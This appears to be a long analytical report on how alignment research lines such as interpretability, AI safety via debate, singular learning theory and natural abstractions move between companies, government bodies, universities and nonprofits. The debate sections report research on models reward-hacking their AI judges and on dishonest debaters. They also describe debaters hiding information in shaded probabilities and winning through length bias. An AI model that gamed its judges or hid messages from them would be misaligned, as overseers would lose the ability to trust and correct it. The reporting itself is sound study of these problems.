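Plenty of people outside the large companies now know how to do this research. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on it, and lists university professors such as David Bau and Yonatan Belinkov among them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has co-authors from Harvard, MIT, two London universities and several nonprofits, as well as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If both companies gave up the work, the line would slow down but probably not end.

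Companies attract many researchers trained elsewhere. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels did their study of sparse autoencoders under Nanda in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. By the end of 2025 Engels was a co-author of the DeepMind team's post on pragmatism, and by May 2026 Kantamneni was at Anthropic. Bilal Chughtai, who wrote *Open Problems* while at the nonprofit Apollo Research, also co-wrote the DeepMind post. Companies gain new researchers without having to pay for their early training, while nonprofits have to replace experienced staff.

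Outsiders also depend on what companies give away, including open models such as Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large set of sparse autoencoders, so others don't have to train their own. Anthropic has published code and trained versions of its natural language autoencoders for open models, and shares some tools through Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can browse a model's features. Universities also have some shared equipment. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation put $9 million into the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, which runs large open models so that researchers elsewhere can study their activations.

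These resources are enough for testing theories of how networks work, but they don't help researchers investigate why an unreleased model misbehaved. In *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, Anthropic asks outsiders to take up work it lacks the capacity for, including other ways of studying what models are thinking, but it doesn't offer access to its models as part of that request.

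OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside groups that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, under rules that cover when they may publish. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to review the company's alignment tests, which may be long enough for a review but is far too short to develop a new method. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of Sam Altman's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

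Start-ups have more money than universities and fewer products to distract them than large AI companies, but they can be bought. Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025, and investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to Longterm Wiki. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Altman spoke to Goodfire several times in 2026, while OpenAI was trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. Anthropic had already invested in Goodfire. The article also reported that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. A purchase would have brought Cammarata back to OpenAI, where he and Olah found the car circuit.

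## AI safety via debate: a line that moved through four employers

### Why a theoretical line can move

Debate is a method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Researchers can work on its theory without access to a company's models and with little funding beyond salaries, so they can take it to whichever employer best suits the next stage.

Geoffrey Irving began this line at OpenAI and has since worked at Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and a nonprofit called Resolution. When he left DeepMind for the government institute, he thought he was setting technical safety research aside, because most of what he wanted to do seemed to fit better in a company. In *Reflections on AISI*, he calls this "a bad take". Some research does need full-scale training runs or complete access to the best models, he writes, but people in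 companies easily come to see that research as the important part. Their safety teams then pursue a fairly narrow range of strategies, which leaves a lot for independent researchers to do.

### What a second debater adds

A person who could never solve a huge puzzle can still check a solution that an AI system writes down. Computer scientists call the class of problems with quickly checkable solutions NP. Many questions have no short proof of this kind. For example, to show that White can force a win in a board game, the system needs a good answer to every reply Black could make. With 30 legal moves at each turn and ten turns left, the game can continue in about 590 trillion ways.

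A debate reduces this to a single game. The debater who says White can win plays White, the other plays Black, and the judge only has to recognise who has won at the end. If the claim is true, a perfect player wins with White whatever Black does. If it is false, a perfect player of Black prevents the win. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, write the general rule like this:

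∃c₁ ∀c₂ ∃c₃ ∀c₄ … v(x, y, c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄, …) = true

Here x is the question, y is the proposed answer and v is the judge. The answer is correct if there is a first argument c₁ such that, for every reply c₂, there is a further argument c₃, and so on, until the judge accepts y.

In 2018 Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, all at OpenAI, showed that debate with optimal play on both sides lets a judge limited to polynomial time settle any problem in PSPACE. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it takes an enormous amount of time. Computer scientists believe it is much larger than NP.

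The 2018 result relied on debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes about the final, simple question. Most of the later theory consists of attempts to do without unlimited computing power.

### Arguments whose flaws nobody can find

Irving hired Beth Barnes at OpenAI to test debate on people. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that she had pairs of people argue about the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. She found and fixed several flaws in the rules, but there was one she could not fix. A dishonest debater could give a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither debater could locate. The honest debater could only say that there was probably a mistake, and the dishonest one would ask why nobody could point to it.

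Barnes described these obfuscated arguments in 2020. Suppose an argument depends on 99 steps, one of which is false. A debater with unlimited computing power would find the false step, but one who has to guess has a 1 in 99 chance of challenging the right one.

In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, then all at Google DeepMind, proposed doubly efficient debate, which works for debaters with limited computing power. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set out the version for questions that involve human judgment:

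1. The first debater works through a computation and, at each step, states the probability that the next bit is 1.
2. The debaters jointly draw a random number, which neither controls, and use it with the stated probability to fix the bit.
3. The second debater can challenge any stated probability, which ends the debate.
4. The judge tests only the challenged step, by sampling, and rules against the first debater if the stated probability is too far off. Without a challenge, the last bit is the answer.

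The judge's work on a challenge does not grow with the length of the computation, but it can still be very large. When K, a measure of how strongly small errors affect the final answer, equals 1, the formula gives tens of millions of samples. If the challenged step is a human judgment, each sample is a separate judgment. The proof therefore establishes how the judge's work grows, but nobody could follow the protocol literally. Brown-Cohen and colleagues returned to the judge's workload in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026). They measured it as the smallest number of bits of the transcript a judge must inspect, and found that even complex tasks need very few human judgments.

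Doubly efficient debate also assumes that the honest debater can carry out the whole computation. If an argument splits into 99 sub-claims at each of three levels, the debater has to work through 970,299 of them.

The same three researchers published prover-estimator debate in 2025. Irving, who had moved to AISI by then, presented it on LessWrong that June. One debater splits a claim into sub-claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, so neither has to locate a hidden flaw. This works if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the sub-claims don't overturn the conclusion. The guarantee holds only on average, so the debaters might still be dishonest on a small share of questions. The honest debater's winning strategy may also depend on the opponent's in complicated ways, which would make it harder to learn.

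### The worst-case protocol

In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removed both weaknesses for the same class of problems. Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun are at the University of Texas at Austin. Their co-authors are Lijie Chen at Berkeley and Brown-Cohen, who is still at Google DeepMind.

In their example, an AI called Alice claims in a social science paper that a statistical assumption is justified because most published papers on the subject support it. Another AI, Bob, looks for mistakes. If Alice says that two thirds of the papers support her when the majority is against her, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. That is a quarter of those she counted in her favour, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching her by checking one of them at random. But if she says that 50 out of 99 papers support her, a single misreported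 paper could change the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. The new protocol lets Bob object that an argument is this fragile, and Alice then loses.

Li and colleagues measure fragility with a quantity from complexity theory called fractional block sensitivity, or ρ. It is 4 for the first version of Alice's argument and 50 for the second. Bob's chance of picking a false sub-claim is at least 1/ρ at each level, so over d levels his chance of catching a false answer is at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, his chance is at least 1 in 64, so running the debate 300 times catches a false answer about 99% of the time, while checking everything could again take 970,299 judgments.

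Under this protocol, honesty is the best strategy for each debater on every question, whatever the other does. Bob does not need to know which sub-claims are false. But Alice must be able to find a robust argument for a true answer and solve its sub-claims, and the judge must be right about the last sub-claim.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, as all previous theory of debate does. In such a protocol, the debaters can ask for a person's verdict but can't examine how the person reached it. An argument with 99 steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 99, so long chains of reasoning remain laborious to check. This is why Irving could still tell 80,000 Hours in 2026 that there was no good solution to obfuscated arguments. The newer protocols avoid the problem by rejecting arguments that are too fragile.

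A proof that honest debaters win also doesn't show that training will produce them. Lechner and colleagues found problems on which two opposed debaters can never learn the right answers, but would after a fixed number of mistakes if they cooperated. They also found that a judge's errors can do much more damage than wrong labels do in ordinary online learning. On some problems, each wrong verdict leads to several wrong answers, and there is no general limit on how many.

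Honest debaters may also cause trouble, because doubly efficient debate tolerates small errors in the probabilities they state. A debater can shade those probabilities to pass on hidden information and still win. Holland and colleagues showed that the amount of hidden information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking for small errors that persist over many rounds, which limits this trick but gives the judge more work.

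### The branch at New York University and Anthropic

While the theorists looked for better rules, Samuel Bowman's group at New York University tested whether debates help human judges. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people argue over answers to questions about long stories, in one or two turns. The debates did not make judges significantly more accurate. Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with human debaters who could read the story while the judge could not. Debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, but it did not help when GPT-4 was the debater.

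Bowman later moved to Anthropic, where Ansh Radhakrishnan was training models to debate in 2023. Both co-authored a 2024 study led by Akbir Khan of University College London, in which stronger language models debated about a story that a weaker judge could not see. The debates made the judge more accurate, and making the debaters more persuasive improved its accuracy further. Also in 2024, Samuel Arnesen and colleagues at New York University trained debaters against copies of themselves, and their judges also became more accurate.

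These results depend on the hidden text. A debater can help by quoting from a story the judge has never seen, but the real problem is judging a system that reasons better than the judge. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind also tested debate on tasks without a hidden text, where it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

The New York branch used Irving's idea but could continue without him. It still had a link to him through Ethan Perez, another co-author of Khan's experiment, who had earlier worked with Irving at DeepMind.

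### Training with debate

Debate is meant to be a way of training models, but most of the earlier experiments did not train any. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate as a training method in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), one model judges another's work, and its verdicts serve as the reward. The model in training often learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is called reward hacking.

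A Gemini 2.5 Flash model trained on hard mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its solutions without seeing the correct answers. In the debate version, the model in training also played a critic that argued the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
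|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers as the reward | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers, a small gain of about two percentage points. Its effect after accuracy peaked matters more. With the judge alone, accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising, whereas debate kept accuracy near its peak. This stability is valuable on tasks without an answer key, where nobody would know when to stop training.

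The result also depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Limits of up to 150 words solved this, but they also keep a critic from explaining a complicated flaw. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will probably lead the players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them in some way.

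The debates were also very short, with one critique and at most one rebuttal. Irving told 80,000 Hours that today's models lose accuracy after a few turns of adversarial exchange, while people can trade dozens or hundreds of points. He therefore doubts that we can learn much from current experiments about debates between superhuman systems.

### Human judges and AI judges

Two months later, Carro, Mester and colleagues compared the two kinds of judge in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about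 the subject, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

The study included 507 people in five conditions. Among those who read a debate and were then asked about the same statements, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who questioned a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and 57.6% is not much better than a coin toss. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

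Debate had less consistent effects on AI judges. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When Carro and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a false belief in its instructions, debate made it slightly more likely to choose the false statement. However, this is a crude imitation of a person's prior belief, since the model may simply be following its instructions.

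Carro and colleagues conclude that their results cast doubt on fully automated training with weak AI judges, which Kenton and colleagues had just done successfully. Only Kenton's team trained the debaters, and they used mathematics, where a critic can point to definite errors. Carro's judges were assessing unfamiliar facts and had to decide whom to trust. Debate may therefore help AI judges most on tasks where developers need it least, because they can already check the answers by other means.

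### Irving's four employers

| Employer | Irving's time there | Length | Work on debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | From summer 2017 to 2019 or later | At least a year and a half | The 2018 result, experiments with people |
| Google DeepMind | From 2022 at the latest to December 2023 | At least 17 months | Preparatory work on language models, doubly efficient debate |
| UK AI Security Institute | From April 2024 to 2026 | About two years | Prover-estimator debate |
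| Resolution | Since 2026 | Less than a year, still running | One of several research areas |

The two company jobs together lasted about six and a half years. Much of Irving's work at DeepMind prepared for debate without using it. Filan (2022) discussed three such projects with him in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*. One used language models to find flaws in other language models, and another taught a model to support its claims with citations, both abilities a debater needs. The third studied how uncertain models should be about the quality of an answer, which matters for a judge.

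Theoretical work on debate nearly stopped during this period. Li and colleagues' history of the theory lists nothing between Barnes's 2020 report and doubly efficient debate in 2023. The experiments in New York overlapped with part of this gap, so someone was working on debate for most of it.

Irving changed employers for reasons that had little to do with debate. In *Why I joined AISI*, he writes that he left company work because safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, and because too few people were doing technical work close to policy. He was also uneasy that his safety work might be speeding up AI. He left AISI for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area. A research line that follows one person is vulnerable to such decisions, even when every employer is willing to continue it.

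### The government institute as a home

Irving first worked at AISI on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular AI system is safe enough to use. As chief scientist he came to spend about 80% of his time advising across the institute's research, mainly on catastrophic risk, and about 20% on alignment, so debate was a small part of his job. The institute had the advantage of having no model to sell. He also found it slightly less bureaucratic than DeepMind when he joined, though it became more bureaucratic as it grew.

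The alignment team did its own research, but Irving described its main bet as building up the field. In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers, with more than £15 million. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and chose 60. Irving wrote on Bluesky that about 100 proposals were very promising and that the fund was £13–17 million short. New partners later brought the total to £27 million.

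OpenAI's $7.5 million made up about a fifth of this. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts the typical grant at between £50,000 and £1 million and says the company has no influence on which projects receive one. It also concedes that AI companies have no comparative advantage in many kinds of useful research, which is close to what Irving concluded after leaving them. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back the fund. Because the institute also tests companies' models, it would be healthier if the fund did not come to rely on their money.

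The 60 projects range from mathematics to economics and cognitive science. Of the three that AISI describes in detail, the closest to debate is by LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded. One part of its system proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Both communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the exchange.

In 2026 several of the people behind this work left AISI for Resolution, which also includes researchers in singular learning theory. Resolution lists Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau among its founders, and more of the alignment team joined them. Holness-Tofts had led the Alignment Project's strategy and operations, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*. AISI kept the fund and planned another round for summer 2026, and Irving remains an adviser. It is unclear how much of the alignment team's own research continued.

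Grants to outside researchers can withstand this kind of loss, because a mathematician in another country can finish a funded project after the official who chose it has left. Replacing the officials is harder because, according to Irving, AISI attracts talented junior researchers much more easily than senior ones. AISI has therefore done more to start research lines elsewhere than to keep this one going.

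### Whether the line depends on Irving

Irving is not an author of any of these five papers from the second half of 2026:

| Paper | Where its authors work | Link to Irving |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, August | Google DeepMind | His former employer; Brown-Cohen is a co-author |
| Holland and colleagues, September | CSIRO, Australia's national science agency | None apparent |
| Li and colleagues, October | Texas, Berkeley, Google DeepMind | Brown-Cohen is a co-author |
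| Carro and colleagues, October | Buenos Aires, Genoa and other universities and institutes | None apparent |
| Lechner and colleagues, November | Vector Institute, two Canadian universities and a small laboratory | None apparent |

Three of the five come from groups with no visible connection to him, although they could have had a grant from the Alignment Project that authorship alone wouldn't show. All three use the earlier results, so debate is doing well by the standard of outside use. Holland and colleagues analyse the 2023 protocol itself, Lechner and colleagues turn the 2018 game into a learning problem, and Carro and colleagues test whether several judges are better than one, which Irving and AISI had suggested.

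Debate research would now survive Irving's departure. Google DeepMind has continued it for almost three years without him, and its 2026 experiment included people from two other alignment research lines: Rohin Shah, who had worked on assistance games as a student at Berkeley, and Senthooran Rajamanoharan from the interpretability team.

The search for better protocols depends on a smaller group. Brown-Cohen co-wrote doubly efficient debate, prover-estimator debate and the worst-case protocol, and also worked on the paper about the judge's time and the training experiment. He stayed at Google DeepMind while Irving moved twice. If the company decided this theory was too far from its products, the line would lose the only person who has worked on every major protocol since 2020. Li, Xun and Chen could continue from their universities, but they have written only one of the main papers.

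## Singular learning theory: from a mathematics department to a nonprofit

### Why a theory might change homes

Universities can support mathematics for decades before anyone finds a use for it. The work may then need computing power, engineers and full-time researchers, whom a nonprofit can often hire faster than a mathematics department can. By this argument, a research line does best if it starts at one kind of institution and moves to another when its needs change.

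Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn from data, is a good test because it recently moved from academia to a nonprofit. Academics had worked on it for about twenty years when a new nonprofit, Timaeus, began applying it to alignment in 2023. Daniel Murfet, the mathematician who led that work, later gave up a tenured post at the University of Melbourne to do it full-time.

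### What the learning coefficient measures

Classical statistics assumes that any change to a model's parameters changes its predictions, but this isn't true of neural networks. In many of them, doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving those coming out leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Mathematicians call such models singular. The more ways one can vary a solution's parameters without affecting its performance, the more degenerate the solution is.

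Sumio Watanabe, a Japanese mathematician, worked out how degeneracy affects learning. His free energy formula gives a score to the region around each solution:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss (error) per example, and λ is the learning coefficient, which is lower for more degenerate solutions. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every setting of the parameters and updates these probabilities as data arrive. It eventually gives most of the probability to the region with the lowest F. The full formula has further terms, which matter less as n grows.

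The learning coefficient, λ, describes how quickly the set of nearly optimal parameters shrinks as the loss allowed above the minimum decreases. Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and its loss exceeds the minimum by w². The excess is at most 0.0001 when w lies between −0.01 and 0.01, a range 0.02 wide. If the excess is w⁴ instead, the range is 0.2 wide. Reducing the allowed excess by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the first range by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 10. The widths are therefore proportional to the allowed excess raised to the powers 1/2 and 1/4, which are the values of λ. The general definition in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives the same values. For an ordinary model with d parameters, λ is d/2, according to *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), and for a singular model it is smaller.

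With a million examples, log n is about 13.8, so the penalty λ log n is about 6.9 for the w² solution and 3.5 for the w⁴ solution. If their losses are equal, and ignoring the smaller terms, the learner gives the region around the flatter w⁴ solution about 32 times as much probability.

The result can change when the losses differ. Suppose the steeper solution's loss is lower by 0.001 per example. After 1,000 examples this advantage adds up to 1, less than the 1.7 difference in penalties, so the flatter solution still wins. After 10,000 examples the advantage is 10 and the difference in penalties is 2.3, so the steeper solution wins. The switch comes at about 1,900 examples. The theory therefore predicts that learning can proceed in jumps, called phase transitions, from simple solutions to more complex and accurate ones.

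This matters for alignment because two networks that behave identically in training can work differently inside, and so act differently in a new situation. Developers shape their models mostly by choosing the training data. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), a podcast interview, Murfet worried that models may learn the patterns developers add to make them behave well less deeply than patterns that explain more of the data, such as those behind reasoning and planning. He hoped the theory could help show which patterns models learn most deeply.

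### From Japan to Melbourne

Watanabe's work rests on a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 about simplifying complicated shapes by changing coordinates. Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe had calculated learning coefficients for one family of models by 2005, and Watanabe published a book on the theory in 2009. Statisticians adopted one of Watanabe's formulas for choosing between models. But only a very small community, mostly in Japan, was working on the theory itself when Murfet took it up in about 2020.

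When Murfet, an algebraic geometer, first opened Watanabe's book, he thought its claim that geometry is useful for statistics could not be true, and he put it away. He returned to it after the success of the Go program AlphaGo and early research on how neural networks improve with scale. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student in London, later asked him whether the theory could help with alignment. Murfet at first said he did not think so, but by mid-2023 he had changed his mind and proposed using the theory to study how structure forms in a network during training.

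Timaeus launched that October with a $142,000 grant through Manifund, a funding platform. Murfet was its research director but stayed at Melbourne, where five of Timaeus's listed collaborators were doctoral students. Two of those students, Edmund Lau and Zhongtian Chen, were lead authors on its first two papers. *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, an introduction that a student of Murfet's wrote with grant funding, called the theory's application to alignment "still speculative".

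For more than a year, the research line was based at both the university and the nonprofit, Timaeus. The university supplied a professor and trained students, and Timaeus could hire people without waiting for an academic post. Timaeus grew from four people to eight by early 2025 and had about $2.5 million for that year.

### A language model's five stages

The main early experiment, reported in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), dates from this period. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues trained a small language model with about three million parameters and estimated its learning coefficient throughout training. For each estimate, they sampled many slightly altered versions of the model and measured how much the loss rose on average. If the loss barely rises, the model is in a flat region and the estimate is low.

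The researchers divided training into stages at the points where the estimate levelled off, then looked for changes in what the model could do and how it did it.

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned to predict the next word from the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common short phrases and began to use word order |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some components began to track the previous word, and the learning coefficient fell |
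| 8,500–17,000 | Other components learned to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

The later ability lets a model predict "Potter" after "Harry" if "Harry Potter" has already appeared once. Mechanistic interpretability researchers had already studied the circuit responsible, so their work provided an independent account of what to look for.

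Four of the five stages therefore matched a recognisable change. This is encouraging but preliminary, because anyone who searches a long period of training may find something that changed. Hoogland and colleagues found similar stages when they repeated the training from different random starting points, which makes coincidence less likely. They did not show that degeneracy causes the changes. The fall in the third stage is also puzzling, because the theory's standard examples describe solutions becoming more complex. The researchers called a full explanation an open problem.

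It was also unclear whether the result would extend to large models. When it launched, Timaeus said the strongest criticism of its approach was that nobody knew how common phase transitions were. In *Embryology of AI*, a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Murfet said nobody expected to see hundreds of clear jumps in a large model, so researchers would need finer instruments. By then, Timaeus had studied models with up to seven billion parameters. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) continued the work on large models.

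One of the finer tools, the susceptibility, measures how a model responds to a small change in its training data. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) used it on a model that generates grids of filled and empty cells. In every training example, filled cells formed a connected path from the bottom of the grid to the top. The measurements suggested that the model would learn this rule more easily from sparser grids, and it did learn faster when the researchers retrained it with more of them. The task is artificial, but the experiment tested a prediction by changing the training data, which is closer to what alignment needs than finding stages of learning after the fact.

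### Why Murfet left a tenured post

In his MATS profile, *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, Murfet says that he left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, but he does not say why. When the host of The Cognitive Revolution asked for the story behind the decision, Murfet talked about the Plato dialogue that Timaeus is named after.

The best evidence comes from Murfet's AXRP interview, about a year before he left. He had thought of mathematics as adding a brick to a wall that people build together. A result was worth the effort if it might otherwise have taken decades to appear. But if AI would soon produce the same result in seconds for a few cents, he had much less reason to spend years on it. He said he found it "quite difficult to continue doing the work I was doing" as he came to believe that AI would soon be able to do this.

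Murfet was explaining why he had changed his subject, which he could do without resigning, so the link to his departure is an inference. The inference is plausible because someone who expects to have little time has a strong reason to give up teaching and other duties. Even tenured professors can conclude that their work should be done faster somewhere else. MIRI's leaders gave up on agent foundations because of similar expectations about AI, whereas Murfet committed himself more fully to his research line.

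The move was less necessary for the research than it may appear, because Murfet had the idea behind the 2024 experiment and coordinated the project while he was still a professor. The move gave Timaeus a full-time research director, but it left Melbourne without the person its students had gathered around.

### What continued in the universities

University work on the theory continued without him. Kurumadani, at the University of Osaka, derived upper limits on λ for networks with one hidden layer, citing the experiments by Murfet's group and noting that exact values help researchers check their estimates. The older mathematical work is therefore now also useful for the newer applications. Drton, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis*, found exact formulas for a model that statisticians use to explain many measurements by a few hidden causes. *Watanabe's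 Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory* (2026) applied the theory to models of how people answer test questions.

None of these three statistical projects needs a large AI model, and their subjects would still interest statisticians if alignment funding disappeared. This makes the mathematical part of the research line much more likely to last than the part that studies neural networks.

Melbourne also kept some of the applied work. Jonathan Manton and Jingge Zhu, who co-wrote the susceptibility paper, are there. Zach Furman, who worked at Timaeus in its first months, is now at the university and still uses the theory to study neural networks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Zachary Furman*. But Rohan Hitchcock, who led the paper as a Melbourne researcher, has moved to Resolution. The supply of students has therefore continued since Murfet's departure so far, but it will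 take several more years to see whether new students keep coming.

### Why Resolution chose to be a separate nonprofit

In June 2026, researchers from Timaeus joined members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, which had worked on debate, to found a larger nonprofit. They called it Sequent, then learned that a friend's start-up already had that name. Two weeks later they renamed it Resolution, partly after the resolution of singularities, the subject of Hironaka's theorem.

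Murfet and three Timaeus colleagues, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi, were among the founders. They and the debate researchers expected their subjects to complement each other. Singular learning theory might show when during training a developer can best influence a model, and debate might help the developer decide what to teach it then.

Resolution considered joining an AI company, which would have made it easier to get access to the best models, keep them secure and see how they were trained. It gave two reasons for staying independent. If its research found only obstacles to alignment, it "might need to yell", which is easier for an independent organisation. It also agreed with Geoffrey Irving, the debate researcher, that companies' safety work is too narrow, and thought that people who joined with other plans would find it hard to resist urgent work on current models.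 In *Import AI 461*, Jack Clark welcomed the new organisation's independence, although he co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies it might criticise.

Resolution's objection to universities is mainly about speed. It expects good research to continue in academia and small nonprofits, but thinks AI companies are moving much faster. It wants theorists and engineers to work together every day, with AI doing a growing share of the mathematics and experiments. Separate groups that exchanged ideas only every six months might have time for just a few exchanges before superintelligence arrived.

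Resolution aims to have 40–80 full-time staff by mid-2028, many of them in Berkeley and others working remotely from places such as London and Melbourne. To keep the advantages of small teams, it plans a federated structure in which a few research directors have substantial freedom to choose their subjects, hire their staff and set their teams' culture. That freedom gives singular learning theory some protection from the other subjects, but the list of research areas can change, and all the directors report to Irving, who has authority over them.

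Resolution's founders admit that they may worsen the field's shortage of experienced researchers who could start new groups, because they are trying to hire the same people. They also have no current plans to take on researchers who need substantial mentoring, and concede that this may leave those researchers with fewer opportunities. That is a serious weakness in an organization hosting singular learning theory, which reached alignment largely through doctoral students. Unless Resolution changes its policy, it will depend on universities to train its next specialists while hiring away people who could teach them.

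### A $160 million grant from one funder

Resolution has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs. The whole grant is 64 times what Timaeus had for 2025. Confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation.

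A grant this large lets Resolution afford things that small nonprofits struggle to fund. It can hire engineers, pay well above academic salaries and buy computing power for experiments on small and medium-sized models. It can also pay for the security that companies may require before they share their best models. The theory had already advanced a long way with a few academics and very little money, so the case for the grant depends on the experiments and automation.

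The risk is that Coefficient Giving is the only funder at the start, so a change in its priorities could hurt both research lines at once. Before the merger, a cut to the British government's budget would have hurt the debate researchers, and the loss of a donor would have hurt Timaeus, but neither would have stopped both. The conditional $52 million may add to the pressure on smaller groups, because it gives Resolution a financial reason to hire quickly.

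Resolution's base grant is large, but it will eventually run out. If Resolution reached 60 staff and spent $600,000 a year on each, including computing power, the grant would last three years. Resolution hopes to raise money from several sources once it has results, and mentions the OpenAI Foundation and donors who may become rich from Anthropic's share sale. These donors would make it less dependent on Coefficient Giving, but their wealth comes from the companies that Resolution wants to be free to criticise. Resolution also plans to pass some of its grant on to outside researchers, which could help smaller groups but would make them depend on the same funder.

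Resolution was only about six months old in December 2026, too young to be evidence that a large nonprofit can keep a research line going. Nonprofits have worked on singular learning theory for just over three years, counting Timaeus and Resolution together, and universities have worked on it for more than twenty. Work continues in both.

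## Natural abstractions and the learning-theoretic agenda: work paid for by grants to individuals

### The case for independent grants

An employer can move a researcher to other work, as OpenAI did with the Superalignment team. A funder that gives a grant to an individual can refuse to renew it but can't reassign the researcher. A stubborn researcher can therefore stay with one question for years, as long as somebody keeps funding the work.

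John Wentworth quit his job as a data scientist in late 2018 and received his first alignment grant about a year later. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, which he wrote in 2021, he expected to earn about $90,000 that year while setting his own agenda. A grant application took him about a day, and he usually got a decision in about a month.

He thinks alignment suits this way of working because nobody yet knows the right way to frame the problem, so the field needs people who are not committed to the strategies of existing organisations. The drawback is that, without a shared framework, independent researchers have to write a lot to explain why their problem matters and why their tools might work, partly so that funders will pay them.

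Wentworth's own research is on natural abstractions. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda has also relied heavily on grants. Each line has had one leading researcher and one close collaborator for much of its history, so they are a good test of what grants to individuals can sustain.

### What a natural latent is

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which he set out on LessWrong in 2020, is that very different minds studying the same world will settle on roughly the same concepts. If he is right, researchers might be able to find a concept inside an AI that matches what people want and make the AI pursue it.

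His standard example is a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their motion, so after a short time only the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box still help predict what the gas will do. This is true for a person, an alien or a superintelligence, because it depends on the gas rather than on the observer.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned this idea into a theorem. A latent is a quantity that an agent doesn't observe but uses to explain what it does observe. It is natural if it meets two conditions:

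- Mediation: once the latent is known, the two observations are independent of each other.
- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to work out the latent.

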